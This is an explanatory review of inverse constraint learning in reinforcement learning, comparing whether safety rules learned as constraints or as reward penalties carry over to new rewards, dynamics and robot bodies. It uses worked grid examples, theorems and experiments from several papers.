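# Whether learned constraints transfer across tasks better than learned reward penalties

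## How rules are learned from demonstrations, as constraints or as penalties

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers the rules people follow by observing what they do. For example, a driver keeps a certain gap to the car in front, and a warehouse worker walks round a wet patch on the floor. Many such rules are hard to write down. The program can store a rule it learns as a constraint or as a penalty. A constraint is a limit that the program must obey however much reward it would gain by breaking it. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the program's score for the task when it breaks the rule. The two forms can produce identical behaviour on the task where the program learned the rule. Researchers disagree about what happens when the goal, the scoring, the surroundings or the machine's body changes.

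In a simple example, an agent (the program or robot that acts) stands in a grid of cells, with its goal four cells to the right. The middle one of the three cells between them is a hole. The agent loses a point for each step, so the straight route over the hole scores −4, while the shortest way around takes six steps and scores −6. A person who knows about the hole goes around it, while an agent that doesn't know about it goes straight. An observer who knows only that each step loses a point sees the person give up two points for no visible reason, and can infer that something is wrong with the straight route.

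Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, describes such a problem as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states (here, cells) and a set of actions (moves). Its dynamics give the probability of each next state once the agent takes an action; they cover the agent's body as well as its environment, since a robot with a weak leg ends up somewhere else than a sound one. The task reward r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a point earned t steps from now counts as γᵗ points. A policy π gives each action a probability in every state, and a trajectory is one run of states and actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward, J(π, r). (The sums for the grid ignore discounting.)

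A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a), which gives each state and action a cost, and a budget ε. The agent must now

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε,

where J(π, c) is the expected total of discounted cost. In the grid, entering the hole costs 1 and everything else costs 0. With ε = 0 the constraint is hard, and the agent may never enter the hole. With ε above 0 it is soft. A soft constraint permits even a very costly state, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out, provided the agent gets there rarely enough to keep the expected total within the budget. Set ε = 0.5 in the grid, and the best policy tosses a coin: it crosses the hole in half its runs and averages −5 points. That is a sensible way to ration fuel and an odd way to treat a hole.

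### Putting a price on cost

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to charge the agent for cost. The Lagrangian of the problem is

J(π, r) − λ(J(π, c) − ε) = J(π, r − λc) + λε,

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price. The term λε does not depend on the policy, so for any given λ the agent faces an ordinary unconstrained problem with the reward r − λc. What remains is to find the right λ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the common recipe: train the agent on r − λc and adjust λ alongside. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is the most widely used approach in safe reinforcement learning. The multiplier goes up while the agent exceeds its budget and comes down once the agent is safe.

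*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) starts λ at 0 and updates it after each round of training. The change is a step size times the amount by which the agent exceeds its budget, J(π, c) − ε, and λ never drops below 0. With the hard constraint in the grid and a step size of 0.5, the agent first crosses the hole and exceeds the budget by 1, so λ rises to 0.5, then 1, 1.5 and 2. At 2 the two routes tie at −6. If the agent still crosses, λ rises to 2.5 and the straight route scores −6.5. The agent then goes round, which meets the budget exactly, so λ stays at 2.5. With a budget of 0.5, λ would never settle, because above 2 the agent goes round and stays under budget, which lowers λ until the agent crosses again. The algorithm handles this by returning an even mixture of the policies from all the rounds, which in the long run crosses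 the hole about half the time.

If rewards and costs have finite bounds and some policy stays strictly inside the budget, the penalized problem with the best λ has the same optimal value as the constrained one. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this theorem. The theorem does not cover a hard constraint on non-negative costs, because no policy can then stay strictly inside the budget, but in a finite grid linear programming duality gives the same result. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that the basic Lagrangian method does not guarantee strict compliance until training has converged, so an agent may well violate the constraint during training.

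Training in the grid produces a cost function (1 at the hole), a budget (0) and a multiplier (2.5). Storing the rule as a constraint means keeping the cost function and the budget, then either fitting a new multiplier for each task or removing the forbidden moves. Storing it as a fixed penalty means keeping the product, −2.5 at the hole, and adding it unchanged to each new task's reward. A re-tuned penalty is a hybrid in which the program learns the cost as a penalty but refits the multiplier on the new task.

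### Inferring the rule from what the expert gave up

So far the agent has known the cost function. Learning it from demonstrations grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward whose best policy reproduces an expert's behaviour. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates this as two nested searches, an outer one over rewards and an inner one that trains a policy for each candidate reward and compares the result with the demonstrations. The answer is never unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so every method needs a further principle for choosing a reward. The most influential principle, maximum entropy, treats the expert as noisily rational, so that the probability of the expert taking a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward.

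A reward inferred in this way combines the task and the rule. Inverse constraint learning separates them, usually by assuming that the learner already knows the task reward and only has to find the constraint. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward narrows them down. The assumption is also often realistic. For example, a reward for reaching a destination quickly is easier to write than a list of everything a decent driver would never do on the way.

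The program learns the constraint in a loop. It starts with no constraint and trains the agent to find the best policy for the task reward alone. It then compares the places the agent and the expert visit. If the agent does something the expert avoids, that behaviour may be forbidden, because the expert could have earned extra reward by doing it but didn't. The program marks such behaviour as forbidden, or raises its cost, and trains the agent again under the new constraint. It repeats this comparison and training until the agent behaves like the expert.

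The constraints the program learns depend on how it chooses what to forbid. In the grid with the hole, the agent first goes straight. If the expert stepped aside at once, any of the three cells on the straight route could be forbidden, though only one is a hole. If the program forbids all three, the agent goes round, but it may take an equally short route on the opposite side from the expert. A crude version of the loop then forbids that side too, although it is safe.

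### Two algorithms

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the choice a matter of likelihood. They take the noisily rational expert from maximum entropy and give zero probability to any trajectory that breaks the constraint set C. For a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ),

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ respects C, and 0 otherwise.

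Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories that C permits, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward and the demonstrations are given, so the numerators are fixed, and the demonstrations become more likely as Z(C) shrinks. The best constraint set therefore removes the most probability from the unconstrained model without removing any demonstration. It forbids what a reward-seeking agent would most likely have done and no expert did. If the grid had only two routes, the straight one and a single detour, the unconstrained model would give the detour a probability of about 0.12. Ten demonstrations that all take the detour would then have a joint probability below one in a billion. Forbidding the hole removes the straight route, which raises that probability to 1.

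If any set of states and actions may count as a constraint, this principle has the useless solution of forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by considering only small candidates: one state, one action, or one feature (a property that several states or actions share). At each round, their algorithm adds the candidate that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when another addition would reduce the difference between the predicted and observed distributions of behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, by less than a set threshold. This greedy selection always removes at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set with the same number of candidates would remove.

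The first test used a nine-by-nine grid and 100 simulated demonstrations. The algorithm recovered constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely have made that move anyway, so its absence did not reveal the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the data closely, but many of its constraints were false. In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The task reward came from earlier walks across the empty floor. The algorithm located the obstacle but did not mark every square of it, and it wrongly marked three empty squares. The method requires known dynamics and demonstrations that all obey the rule, and its formula is exact only if actions have deterministic outcomes.

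Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidates with a neural network, so that the method could handle continuous movement and unknown dynamics. Their illustration has two bridges, with a lion on the shorter one. The simulator in which the agent trains leaves the lion out, and the expert's longer route is the only sign of it. The network takes a state and an action and returns a number ζ between 0 and 1, near 1 for behaviour it classes as permitted, and the cost is 1 − ζ. To make the demonstrations likelier, each update of the network follows the difference

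(average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's trajectories),

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. The update raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes. Where both go equally often, the two pushes cancel. An extra term favours values near 1, which discourages the network from forbidding more than it needs to.

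Between updates, the agent trains under the current network with a multiplier, as in the Lagrangian method. Anwar and colleagues aim for hard constraints, but ζ never quite reaches 1, so every move uses a little of the budget and no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero. They therefore use a very small positive budget. Retraining the agent after every update would be slow, so they reuse trajectories from an older policy, weight each step to correct for the difference, and stop when the old and new policies differ too much.

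Two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, were forbidden to go behind a certain line, which matters because both run backwards more easily than forwards. The agents reached the expert's level of reward, and the learned rule could also be used with other bodies and rewards. A third test uses the word "constraint" more broadly. On a racetrack where each golden tile is worth three points, an unconstrained agent shuttles back and forth over one tile and never completes a lap. Constraints learned from an expert who drove round the track stopped this behavior.

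### Three levels, or two

The whole loop fits into one expression, which Kim and colleagues derived and later work has largely adopted. With πᴱ for the expert's policy, the program solves

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(πᴱ, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

The quantity expands to J(πᴱ, r) − J(π, r) + λ(J(π, c) − J(πᴱ, c)). At the innermost level, the agent finds the best policy it can for the reward r − λc. One level up, λ rises for as long as the agent incurs more cost than the expert. At the outermost level, the cost function changes to assign more cost to behaviour that the agent shows and the expert does not. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of the learned cost functions yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true rule hardly more than the expert does. The theorem concerns the agent's behaviour on the source task, where the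 demonstrations took place. It does not guarantee that the cost function is the true one, and different cost functions can yield policies that meet the same bounds.

Three nested searches are awkward to run, and Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one of them is superfluous. λ and c enter the expression only as the product λc. If the program may choose any non-negative multiple of any cost function it considers, then a search over c alone already covers every possible product, and the multiplier can go:

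max over c, min over π of J(πᴱ, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

Learning a rule as a penalty is inverse reinforcement learning with a known task reward. Yue and colleagues add a learned term, Δr, to that reward and call the method inverse reward correction. The network has to learn how large the penalty is as well as where it applies, so an output between 0 and 1 is no longer enough. Hugessen and colleagues therefore let the cost grow without limit, and push it towards zero only on the states that the expert visits.

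In the grid, the three-level method ends with a cost of 1 at the hole and a multiplier above 2. The two-level method ends with a single penalty above 2. The demonstrations do not determine this penalty more precisely, because 2.1 and 200 both make the agent go around the hole.

Either way, the agent has to explore or learn from existing data that may include violations, and an agent that explores under a half-learned rule will sometimes break the real one. Control engineers have also inferred constraints by assuming that an expert's trajectory is the best the constraint allows, so any small change that would raise the reward must violate the constraint. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions express this in equations, and a solver can search for a constraint that satisfies them on all the demonstrations at once. An early version of the approach, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou,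 Berenson and Ozay, 2018), sampled trajectories with higher reward than the demonstrated ones and treated them as unsafe, because the expert would otherwise have taken them. This required known dynamics. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead fits a local model of the dynamics to the demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward. These serve as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour, so no machine has to carry it out.

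### What can change, and what can go wrong

Transfer means learning a rule in one setting, the source, and using it in another, the target. The simplest change is a new task reward in the same environment. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A new start or goal is often formally a new reward too, but it also sends the agent through places the expert never went near, where the learned rule is largely a guess.

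A learned constraint may not hold when the dynamics change. If the floor of the grid becomes slippery, the cells beside the hole are no longer safe to walk on, even though the hole hasn't moved. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) separately tests the original grid, new goals in the same grid, and a grid with the same structure but different dynamics. Learned rewards may not transfer to new dynamics either. Earlier work showed that they can if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) looks for the choice of dynamics that needs the fewest demonstrations.

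A new body changes the dynamics and often how a state is described. Anwar and colleagues wanted to transfer a rule from the Ant, whose state has 113 numbers, to a simple point-shaped robot. They had to train the network on horizontal position alone, because the rest of the Ant's state has no counterpart in the point robot. A rule can survive such a move if it concerns something both bodies have, such as position, but not if it concerns how to bend a knee. Experiments also tend to change several things at once. In the target grids of Yue and colleagues, the reward for reaching the goal rises from 1 point to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, so we cannot tell from a failure alone which change caused it.

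A transferred rule can fail by letting the agent break the true rule, or by forbidding things that are harmless. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes both failures. Some agents cross states of doubtful safety because the reward there is high, and others avoid everything outside the demonstrations. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Yue and colleagues note that a program can trivially secure safety by blocking every departure from the expert's path, but the resulting policy is poor.

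When a learned constraint forbids too much, the error is easy to overlook on the source task, because an agent that copies the expert never needs the states it wrongly forbids. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most of the algorithms it tested learned policies close to the expert's, yet in most settings the constraint they recovered was larger than the true one. The extra restrictions hurt performance when a new reward requires a safe path that no expert happened to take.

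A single score is weak evidence of transfer. An agent that stands still gets a perfect violation score, and an agent can earn a high reward by breaking the rule. Hugessen and colleagues report both the share of runs with at least one violation and the reward that the agent collects before its first violation. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* scales reward so that the best safe policy scores 1, which means that an agent scoring above 1 must have broken the rule.

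## The case that constraints transfer and penalties do not

A learned penalty is about as large as the source task required. Training increases the penalty while the agent still breaks the rule, but once the agent behaves like the expert, nothing in the demonstrations increases it further. If a new task offers more reward for breaking the rule, that reward may exceed the penalty, and the agent will then have an incentive to break it. A hard constraint forbids breaking the rule however large the reward is.

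Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two routes to a goal. The shorter route earns 10 points but passes through a state that the expert avoids, and the longer route earns 9. A program can explain the expert's choice with either a constraint that closes the state or a penalty of 1 + η for entering it, where η is any positive number. With the penalty, the shorter route is worth 9 − η, so the agent takes the longer one, as the expert did. If the longer route earns only 9 − 2η in a new environment, an agent with the constraint still takes it, but an agent with the penalty goes through the avoided state because 9 − η is more than 9 − 2η. If η is 0.1, the agent with the penalty switches routes when the longer one loses just 0.2 points, even though the shorter one earns no more than before.

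Learned constraints and learned penalties fit the demonstrations equally well but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, which Liu and colleagues describe as a difference in inductive bias. A constraint is the better guess only if the true rule is a ban. A driver who avoids a toll road to save two pounds should take it when the free road floods, so a penalty would transfer correctly. The case for constraints is therefore strongest for safety rules, where no gain on the task justifies a violation.

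Penalties also differ from one another, since any η above zero explains the expert in the example but each value fails at a different point. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, a 2025 paper, describes this as a general problem of inverse reinforcement learning, in which rewards that explain the same behaviour can have different best policies in a target environment. Some methods choose the policy with the smallest loss under the least favourable of these rewards, and others minimise the average loss over all of them. Both approaches are more cautious than picking one reward that fits.

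Yue and colleagues developed the argument through theorems and experiments. Hugessen and colleagues had shown that a simplified method without a multiplier could match or beat the three-level one, and Yue and colleagues asked whether that result would hold in a new environment. To give the penalty a reasonable chance, they kept it separate from the old task's reward so that it could be added to the new task's reward.

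### A grid with two columns

Yue and colleagues work through an example on a grid two cells wide and five high. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and receives 10 points for reaching the goal in the top-left corner. A hard constraint forbids it from entering the middle cell of the left-hand column. Moves always succeed, and the discount factor is 0.7.

The agent chooses its route one cell above the start. Going straight up through the forbidden cell takes three moves, so that route is worth 10 × 0.7² = 4.9. Going around through the right-hand column takes five moves and is worth 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.401. An agent with no rule goes up. A penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell reduces the value of going up to 1.9, so the agent turns right, as the expert does. Any penalty above 2.499 would have the same effect, so 3 leaves a margin of about 0.5.

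In the target environment, the reward for reaching the goal is 20 and the penalty is still 3. The agent moves at random 30 per cent of the time in four of the ten cells. Three of those cells are in the right-hand column, on or beside the safe route.

| | Up, through the forbidden cell | Right, around it |
|---|---|---|
| Source, no rule | 4.9 | 2.401 |
| Source, penalty of 3 | 1.9 | 2.401 |
| Target, penalty of 3 | 6.8 | 4.046 |
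| Target, hard constraint | not available | 4.046 |

The agent with the penalty now goes up. (Both target values leave out the random moves in the decision cell itself, which would narrow the gap without reversing it.)

The example changes the reward and the dynamics together, but their effects can be separated. If moves still always succeeded, the safe route would be worth 4.802 in the target, still less than the shortcut's 6.8. The higher reward is therefore enough to defeat the penalty, and the random moves only add to the shortcut's advantage. With reliable moves, the shortcut's advantage before the penalty is just under a quarter of the goal reward, so a penalty of 3 stops working once the goal reward rises by a fifth, to about 12. A penalty of 6 would have kept the agent off the shortcut even in the target, so the example shows that a penalty of 3 is too small but leaves open whether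 a larger one would be enough.

### What the constraint guarantees

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that a learned cost function still keeps the agent safe in a new environment, within limits. Their proof starts from actions that the expert never takes in a given state, even though they would earn more reward. Such an action must break the rule, or the expert would have taken it. An action's reward advantage is the expected reward of taking it once and then following the expert, minus the expected reward of following the expert throughout. The state-action pairs with a positive advantage form the critical region.

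A cost function that explains the expert has to give each of these tempting actions a higher expected cost than the expert's own behaviour. Other actions need no extra cost, since the expert had no reason to take them. When the budget is zero, a policy that takes a costly action with any probability breaks the constraint. So if an action is in the critical region of both the source and the target, the transferred cost function rules it out in the target, however large the reward there.

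The guarantee covers only the overlap between the two critical regions. Suppose the bottom-right corner of the two-column grid is also a hole. A path through that corner is no shorter than the expert's path, so the expert loses nothing by avoiding it, and the demonstrations contain no evidence that the corner is dangerous. If the target task gives a bonus for visiting the corner, the agent may well walk into the hole, whether it stored the rule as a constraint or as a penalty. Yue and colleagues assume that the two regions overlap somewhere, but they don't say how much of the danger in a typical target task lies in the overlap.

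The proof also requires a sufficiently accurate estimate of the cost. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that a learned constraint depends on the demonstrator's dynamics, which raises a separate doubt about what the program has learned.

### When the penalty fails

A second theorem gives conditions under which a transferred penalty leads to a violation. It compares the values of the actions in a single state. In the source, with the penalty in place, no action, including the forbidden one, is worth more than the expert's. Moving to the target changes these values. If the forbidden action's value rises enough relative to the expert's to close the gap between them, and also exceeds the value of every other action, the agent will choose it.

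In the two-column grid, the forbidden action has a value 0.501 lower than turning right in the source task. Moving to the target task adds 4.9 to the value of the forbidden action and 1.645 to the value of turning right. The forbidden action therefore gains 3.255 relative to turning right, and its value ends up 2.754 higher.

The theorem is close to bookkeeping. The agent picks the action with the highest value, and the theorem spells out what it takes for that to be the forbidden one. It doesn't tell us how often real changes of task meet the conditions, and a bigger penalty makes them harder to meet by widening the gap. Its main use is that it leads to an account of where the changes in value come from. Yue and colleagues divide the change in an action's value into three parts:

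change in value = reward shift + transition shift + policy shift.

The reward shift occurs because the new task gives different rewards, the transition shift because actions lead to different states than before, and the policy shift because the agent behaves differently afterwards. All three affect an agent that carries a penalty, because it optimizes only the sum of the penalty and the task reward.

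An agent with a cost function tracks expected cost separately from task reward, so a higher reward can make a violation more tempting without lowering its expected cost. The reward shift therefore disappears, and only the other two parts remain. This is the most general form of the case for constraints, and it holds even if the ban isn't absolute.

### Soft constraints

The strict guarantee fails for soft constraints. With a positive budget, no state is completely ruled out, because discounting shrinks the cost of a late visit. At a discount factor of 0.7, a cost of 1 incurred twelve steps from now counts as about 0.014. New dynamics can also bring a forbidden action back within the budget.

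Yue and colleagues recover the guarantee under two further conditions. The dynamics must stay the same, and every policy optimal in the source must also be optimal in the target. The second condition is very restrictive, since people usually want to transfer a rule because the new task calls for different behaviour.

The policy shift affects the cost account too. A new reward changes what the agent does after the action in question, which changes the expected future cost. Yue and colleagues' one-page summary of their work lists only new transitions as an influence on a transferred soft constraint, but the appendix of the full paper also includes the policy shift. The cost function therefore avoids only the direct effect of a new reward.

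A safe agent may be useless, so Yue and colleagues ask when a transferred cost function still permits good performance. They take the policy that would be best under the true rule, score it with the learned cost in the target environment, and measure how far it falls short of the best available score. A large shortfall means that the learned cost punishes behaviour the true rule permits. They can bound the shortfall if the true rule is the same in both environments and the agent visits every permitted state with some minimum frequency. The bound tightens as the environments' dynamics become more alike and as the learned cost approaches the true one. They don't attempt this analysis for penalties because they put safety before performance.

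### The price of learning a constraint

Constraints take more data to learn. Yue and colleagues compare the two methods in a setting where the program can query any state and action, and receives a sample of the next state and of what the expert does in the current one. It spreads its queries evenly. For S states, A actions and a target accuracy of ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most

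penalty: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

constraint: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward and σ is a factor that depends on the problem. The bound for constraints is worse by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². That is about 11 at the discount factor of 0.7 in their grids, and 10,000 at 0.99, a common choice for long tasks.

The program uses the extra samples to estimate the reward advantage. To learn a penalty, it only has to make the expert's actions the best choice. To learn a constraint, it must also find which other actions would have earned more than the expert's, because only those must be forbidden. This is hardest when a forbidden shortcut is only slightly better than the safe route. The factor σ grows as the smallest non-zero advantage shrinks, which makes the bound much larger.

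These are upper limits on the number of samples, and either method may need far fewer in practice. The two limits are also not strictly comparable, because the accuracy ε measures errors in penalties in one formula and errors in costs in the other. Still, the penalty method converged in fewer rounds in the experiments, which suggests that the difference is real even if its exact size is uncertain.

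Liu and colleagues consider combining the advantages of both approaches by learning a penalty, which is easier, and then converting it into a constraint. The learned penalty is the product of the multiplier and the cost, so recovering the cost requires finding the best multiplier, which amounts to solving the constrained problem. They doubt that this would be easier than learning the constraint directly, though they think it is worth trying. The difficulty matters most for soft constraints, where the program has to compare the cost with a budget in the same units. For a hard constraint, any positive cost rules out the cell, so the scale of the cost doesn't matter.

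Learning constraints may also be getting easier. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2025), the companion paper that supplies the bound for constraints, proposes ways of choosing where to explore instead of sampling evenly. On simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses only safe demonstrations, recovered constraints more accurately than an earlier method that also needs data from policies that may have broken them.

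### The experiments

The main experiment uses four seven-by-seven grids. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and can move in eight directions. The goal is in the top-right corner in three grids and the top-left corner in the other. Reaching it gives the only reward, which is 1 in the source grids and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the target grids. Entering a forbidden cell incurs a cost of 1. Random moves are twice as common in the target grids as in the source grids. Both methods learn from the same kind of expert in the source, and Yue and colleagues then use what each method learned to train an agent in the target. They used three random seeds throughout.

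In the source grids, both methods learned safe policies, and the penalty method learned them sooner. In the target grids, agents with transferred penalties entered forbidden cells, while agents with transferred cost functions reduced their costs to zero and earned about as much reward as an expert trained in the target.

Yue and colleagues added the learned penalty to the target reward unchanged. Because the goal is the only source of reward, a goal worth seven times as much also multiplies the gain from every shortcut by seven. This is equivalent to keeping the old reward and cutting the penalty to a seventh. The strongest penalties in their plots are only around −0.4, which was enough when the whole task was worth 1 point. In contrast, they used the cost function in a new constrained problem on the target task, where the multiplier can rise again until the agent complies. So the experiment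 compares a fixed weight with an adaptive one, as well as a penalty with a constraint.

A smaller test in the first grid isolates the effect of the reward. It uses a soft constraint with a very tight budget of 0.015, which allows an agent to enter a forbidden cell on its third step in only about one run in 23. Yue and colleagues raised the goal reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and kept the dynamics fixed. The penalty was safe at rewards up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 upward. The cost function was safe at all six rewards.

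This is the most informative result in the paper, although it comes from one small grid. As the theory predicts, the penalty works up to a certain reward and fails beyond it. The limit is close to the source reward, since an increase of 60 per cent is modest for a new task. The cost function remained safe here, which is also encouraging for the constraint view because the hard-constraint theorem doesn't apply to this case.

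The last experiment uses the HalfCheetah robot, again with the region behind a line off limits. The robot earns reward for the distance it covers and loses some for large movements. Both methods learned from a fixed set of expert demonstrations. In the target, Yue and colleagues multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every number the robot observes. They again ran three seeds. The penalty method reached a zero violation rate sooner in the source, but it failed to prevent violations in the target, where the cost function transferred better.

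It isn't clear whether the higher reward or the noise caused this failure. A reward 10 per cent higher has the same effect as a penalty about 9 per cent lower, so if the reward was responsible, the learned penalty must have been barely large enough to begin with. The noise could have caused the failure by, for example, making the robot misjudge how close it was to the line. A run with the higher reward and no noise would have shown whether the reward alone was enough to cause it.

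### Replies and follow-up work

The survey by Liu and colleagues and the paper by Yue and colleagues share three authors, so the main statements of this view are not independent. The survey also acknowledges that there is little evidence. It lists transfer to a different reward among the open problems, and notes that an existing method for making learned constraints robust handles only changes in dynamics and that most tests are in simulation.

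*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) is the closest thing to an outside test. It compares learned constraints with learned rewards in new environments. Its rules involve the order of events. For example, an agent must always avoid red areas, and must avoid blue ones until it has reached a green one. Each rule is a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A genetic algorithm searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the agent's earlier attempts break. The agent then trains under that formula, and its new attempts help to select the next one.

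Cho and colleagues tested this method on wiping a surface, sliding a peg into a shallow hole with a gripper, and two navigation tasks. They compared it with five other methods. Three of these, including the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and the method of Kim and colleagues, learn a cost for each step, and the other two learn a reward. Each method learned its rule or reward in one set of environments, and new agents then trained with it in environments that had larger workspaces, wavy surfaces or steeply tilted holes.

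The three rival methods that learn constraints all broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs in the new environments. So did the rival reward-learning methods, except for one on the wiping task, whose agent often got stuck at the starting point. A cost for each separate step can't express "avoid blue until you reach green", because whether blue is allowed depends on where the agent has already been. The temporal formulas can, and they had the lowest violation rates throughout. These results show that a learned constraint can transfer badly, but they don't quite test Yue and colleagues' claim, because the reward-learning methods learned a whole reward rather than a penalty added to a known one.

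Even the temporal formulas led to violations in 63.3 per cent of runs with the peg. This is partly because a single bad time step counts as a violation, and most of the breaches were slight. Cho and colleagues also attribute the violations to the multiplier, which softens the constraint and lets the agent trade some compliance for reward in unfamiliar settings. Among runs that obeyed the learned formula, using one sample formula per task, violations of the true rule averaged 7.8 per cent. The program had learned the rule fairly well, but the agent didn't fully obey it. This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument, because an agent that enforces a ban with a multiplier still faces a penalty for violations, and a large reward can outweigh that penalty until the multiplier has risen far enough.

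The claim that learned rewards transfer poorly faces a different challenge. Yue and colleagues assume a single expert in a single environment, whereas Villin and colleagues collect demonstrations under several different dynamics, first trying each in turn and then choosing the ones that most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove a bound on how many demonstrations suffice to make the learned reward usable under any dynamics, and the rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available to choose from. This weakens any general claim that rewards can't transfer. The penalty in the two-column grid still fails, though, because a larger task reward leads the agent to break the rule even when the dynamics stay the same.

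## The case that learning a penalty loses nothing

A program that learns a rule as a penalty can still apply it as a constraint in a new task, by using the learned function as the constraint's cost and fitting a new multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues argue that a rule reused this way transfers as well as one learned with a multiplier from the start. If they are right, the penalties that Yue and colleagues transferred failed because of how the agents used them, not because they were learned in the simpler way.

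Hugessen and colleagues have in mind control systems that people already run safely. Power network operators, for example, combine automatic control with human monitoring, and their decisions follow safety rules that nobody has fully written down. A program that imitates the operators generally can't outperform them, but one that infers only the safety rules from their decisions could follow those rules while learning to run the network better.

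### Why the multiplier can go

To judge a candidate cost function, the program takes the expert's total of reward minus penalty and subtracts the highest total that any policy could reach. This margin is never above zero, because an agent could always copy the expert. It equals zero when no policy beats the expert's, so the program searches for a cost function that raises the margin to zero.

In the grid with the hole, the straight route scores −4 and the detour −6. Without a penalty, the margin is −2. A penalty of 1 at the hole lowers the straight route to −5 and raises the margin to −1, and any penalty of 2 or more raises it to zero.

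Hugessen and colleagues prove that the three-level and two-level methods have the same best margin if the candidate cost functions form a convex cone. A set of functions is a convex cone if adding two members, or multiplying a member by a non-negative number, always gives another member. For example, the set of all non-negative cost functions is a convex cone.

Setting λ to 1 turns the three-level search into the two-level search, so the three-level search's best margin is at least as high. Conversely, if the three-level search returns a cost function c and a multiplier λ, their product λc also belongs to the cone, so the two-level search can return λc and reach the same margin. The best margins are therefore equal. This argument relies only on the scaling property.

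A classifier with outputs between 0 and 1 fails the condition, since doubling an output of 0.8 gives 1.6, which the network can't produce. In the grid, the largest penalty it could put on the hole is 1, so the margin would stay at −1 and the agent would still cross. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up by the same team, therefore rules out any output function with an upper limit. The three-level method can use a classifier because the multiplier can scale the output above 1.

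The second part of the theorem shows that, under stronger assumptions, the two-level problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Rewards and costs must be weighted sums of the same features, with weights of either sign. A policy's expected total then depends only on how much of each feature it collects on average. The two problems now differ only in the order of the choices. Inverse reinforcement learning picks a policy that does as well as possible against the least favourable reward, while constraint learning picks a cost function and lets the agent respond. Hugessen and colleagues use a standard result, Sion's minimax theorem, to show that the order doesn't matter here. However, weights of either sign allow negative costs, which are bonuses. Their algorithm keeps the cost positive so that it can only discourage the agent, and it therefore relies on the first part of the theorem.

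The simplification loses Kim and colleagues' theoretical guarantee about the agent's behaviour. That guarantee requires a compact set of cost functions, and a cone isn't compact because its members can be arbitrarily large. Hugessen and colleagues accept this loss because the guarantee often doesn't apply to deep neural networks anyway.

Hugessen and colleagues describe the functions that the two methods learn as equivalent up to a constant factor. The theorem shows this only for the sets of possible answers, and two runs may return different members of the set. In the grid, one run might penalise only the hole and another all three cells on the straight route. Both reach a margin of zero, but neither cost function is a multiple of the other.

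### Performance on the source task

Hugessen and colleagues tested two versions of their method. The basic version, IRL-Base, clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales rewards by their running mean and variance. Capping the cost technically breaks the cone condition, but rescaling the rewards should keep the necessary penalties below 20.

IRL-Plus removes the ceiling and instead discourages high costs in the states that the expert visits. It also trains separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because the task reward stays fixed while the learned cost keeps changing. Finally, it periodically resets the last layer of a network, because networks tend to retain what they learn early in training, when the agent has learned little about the rule.

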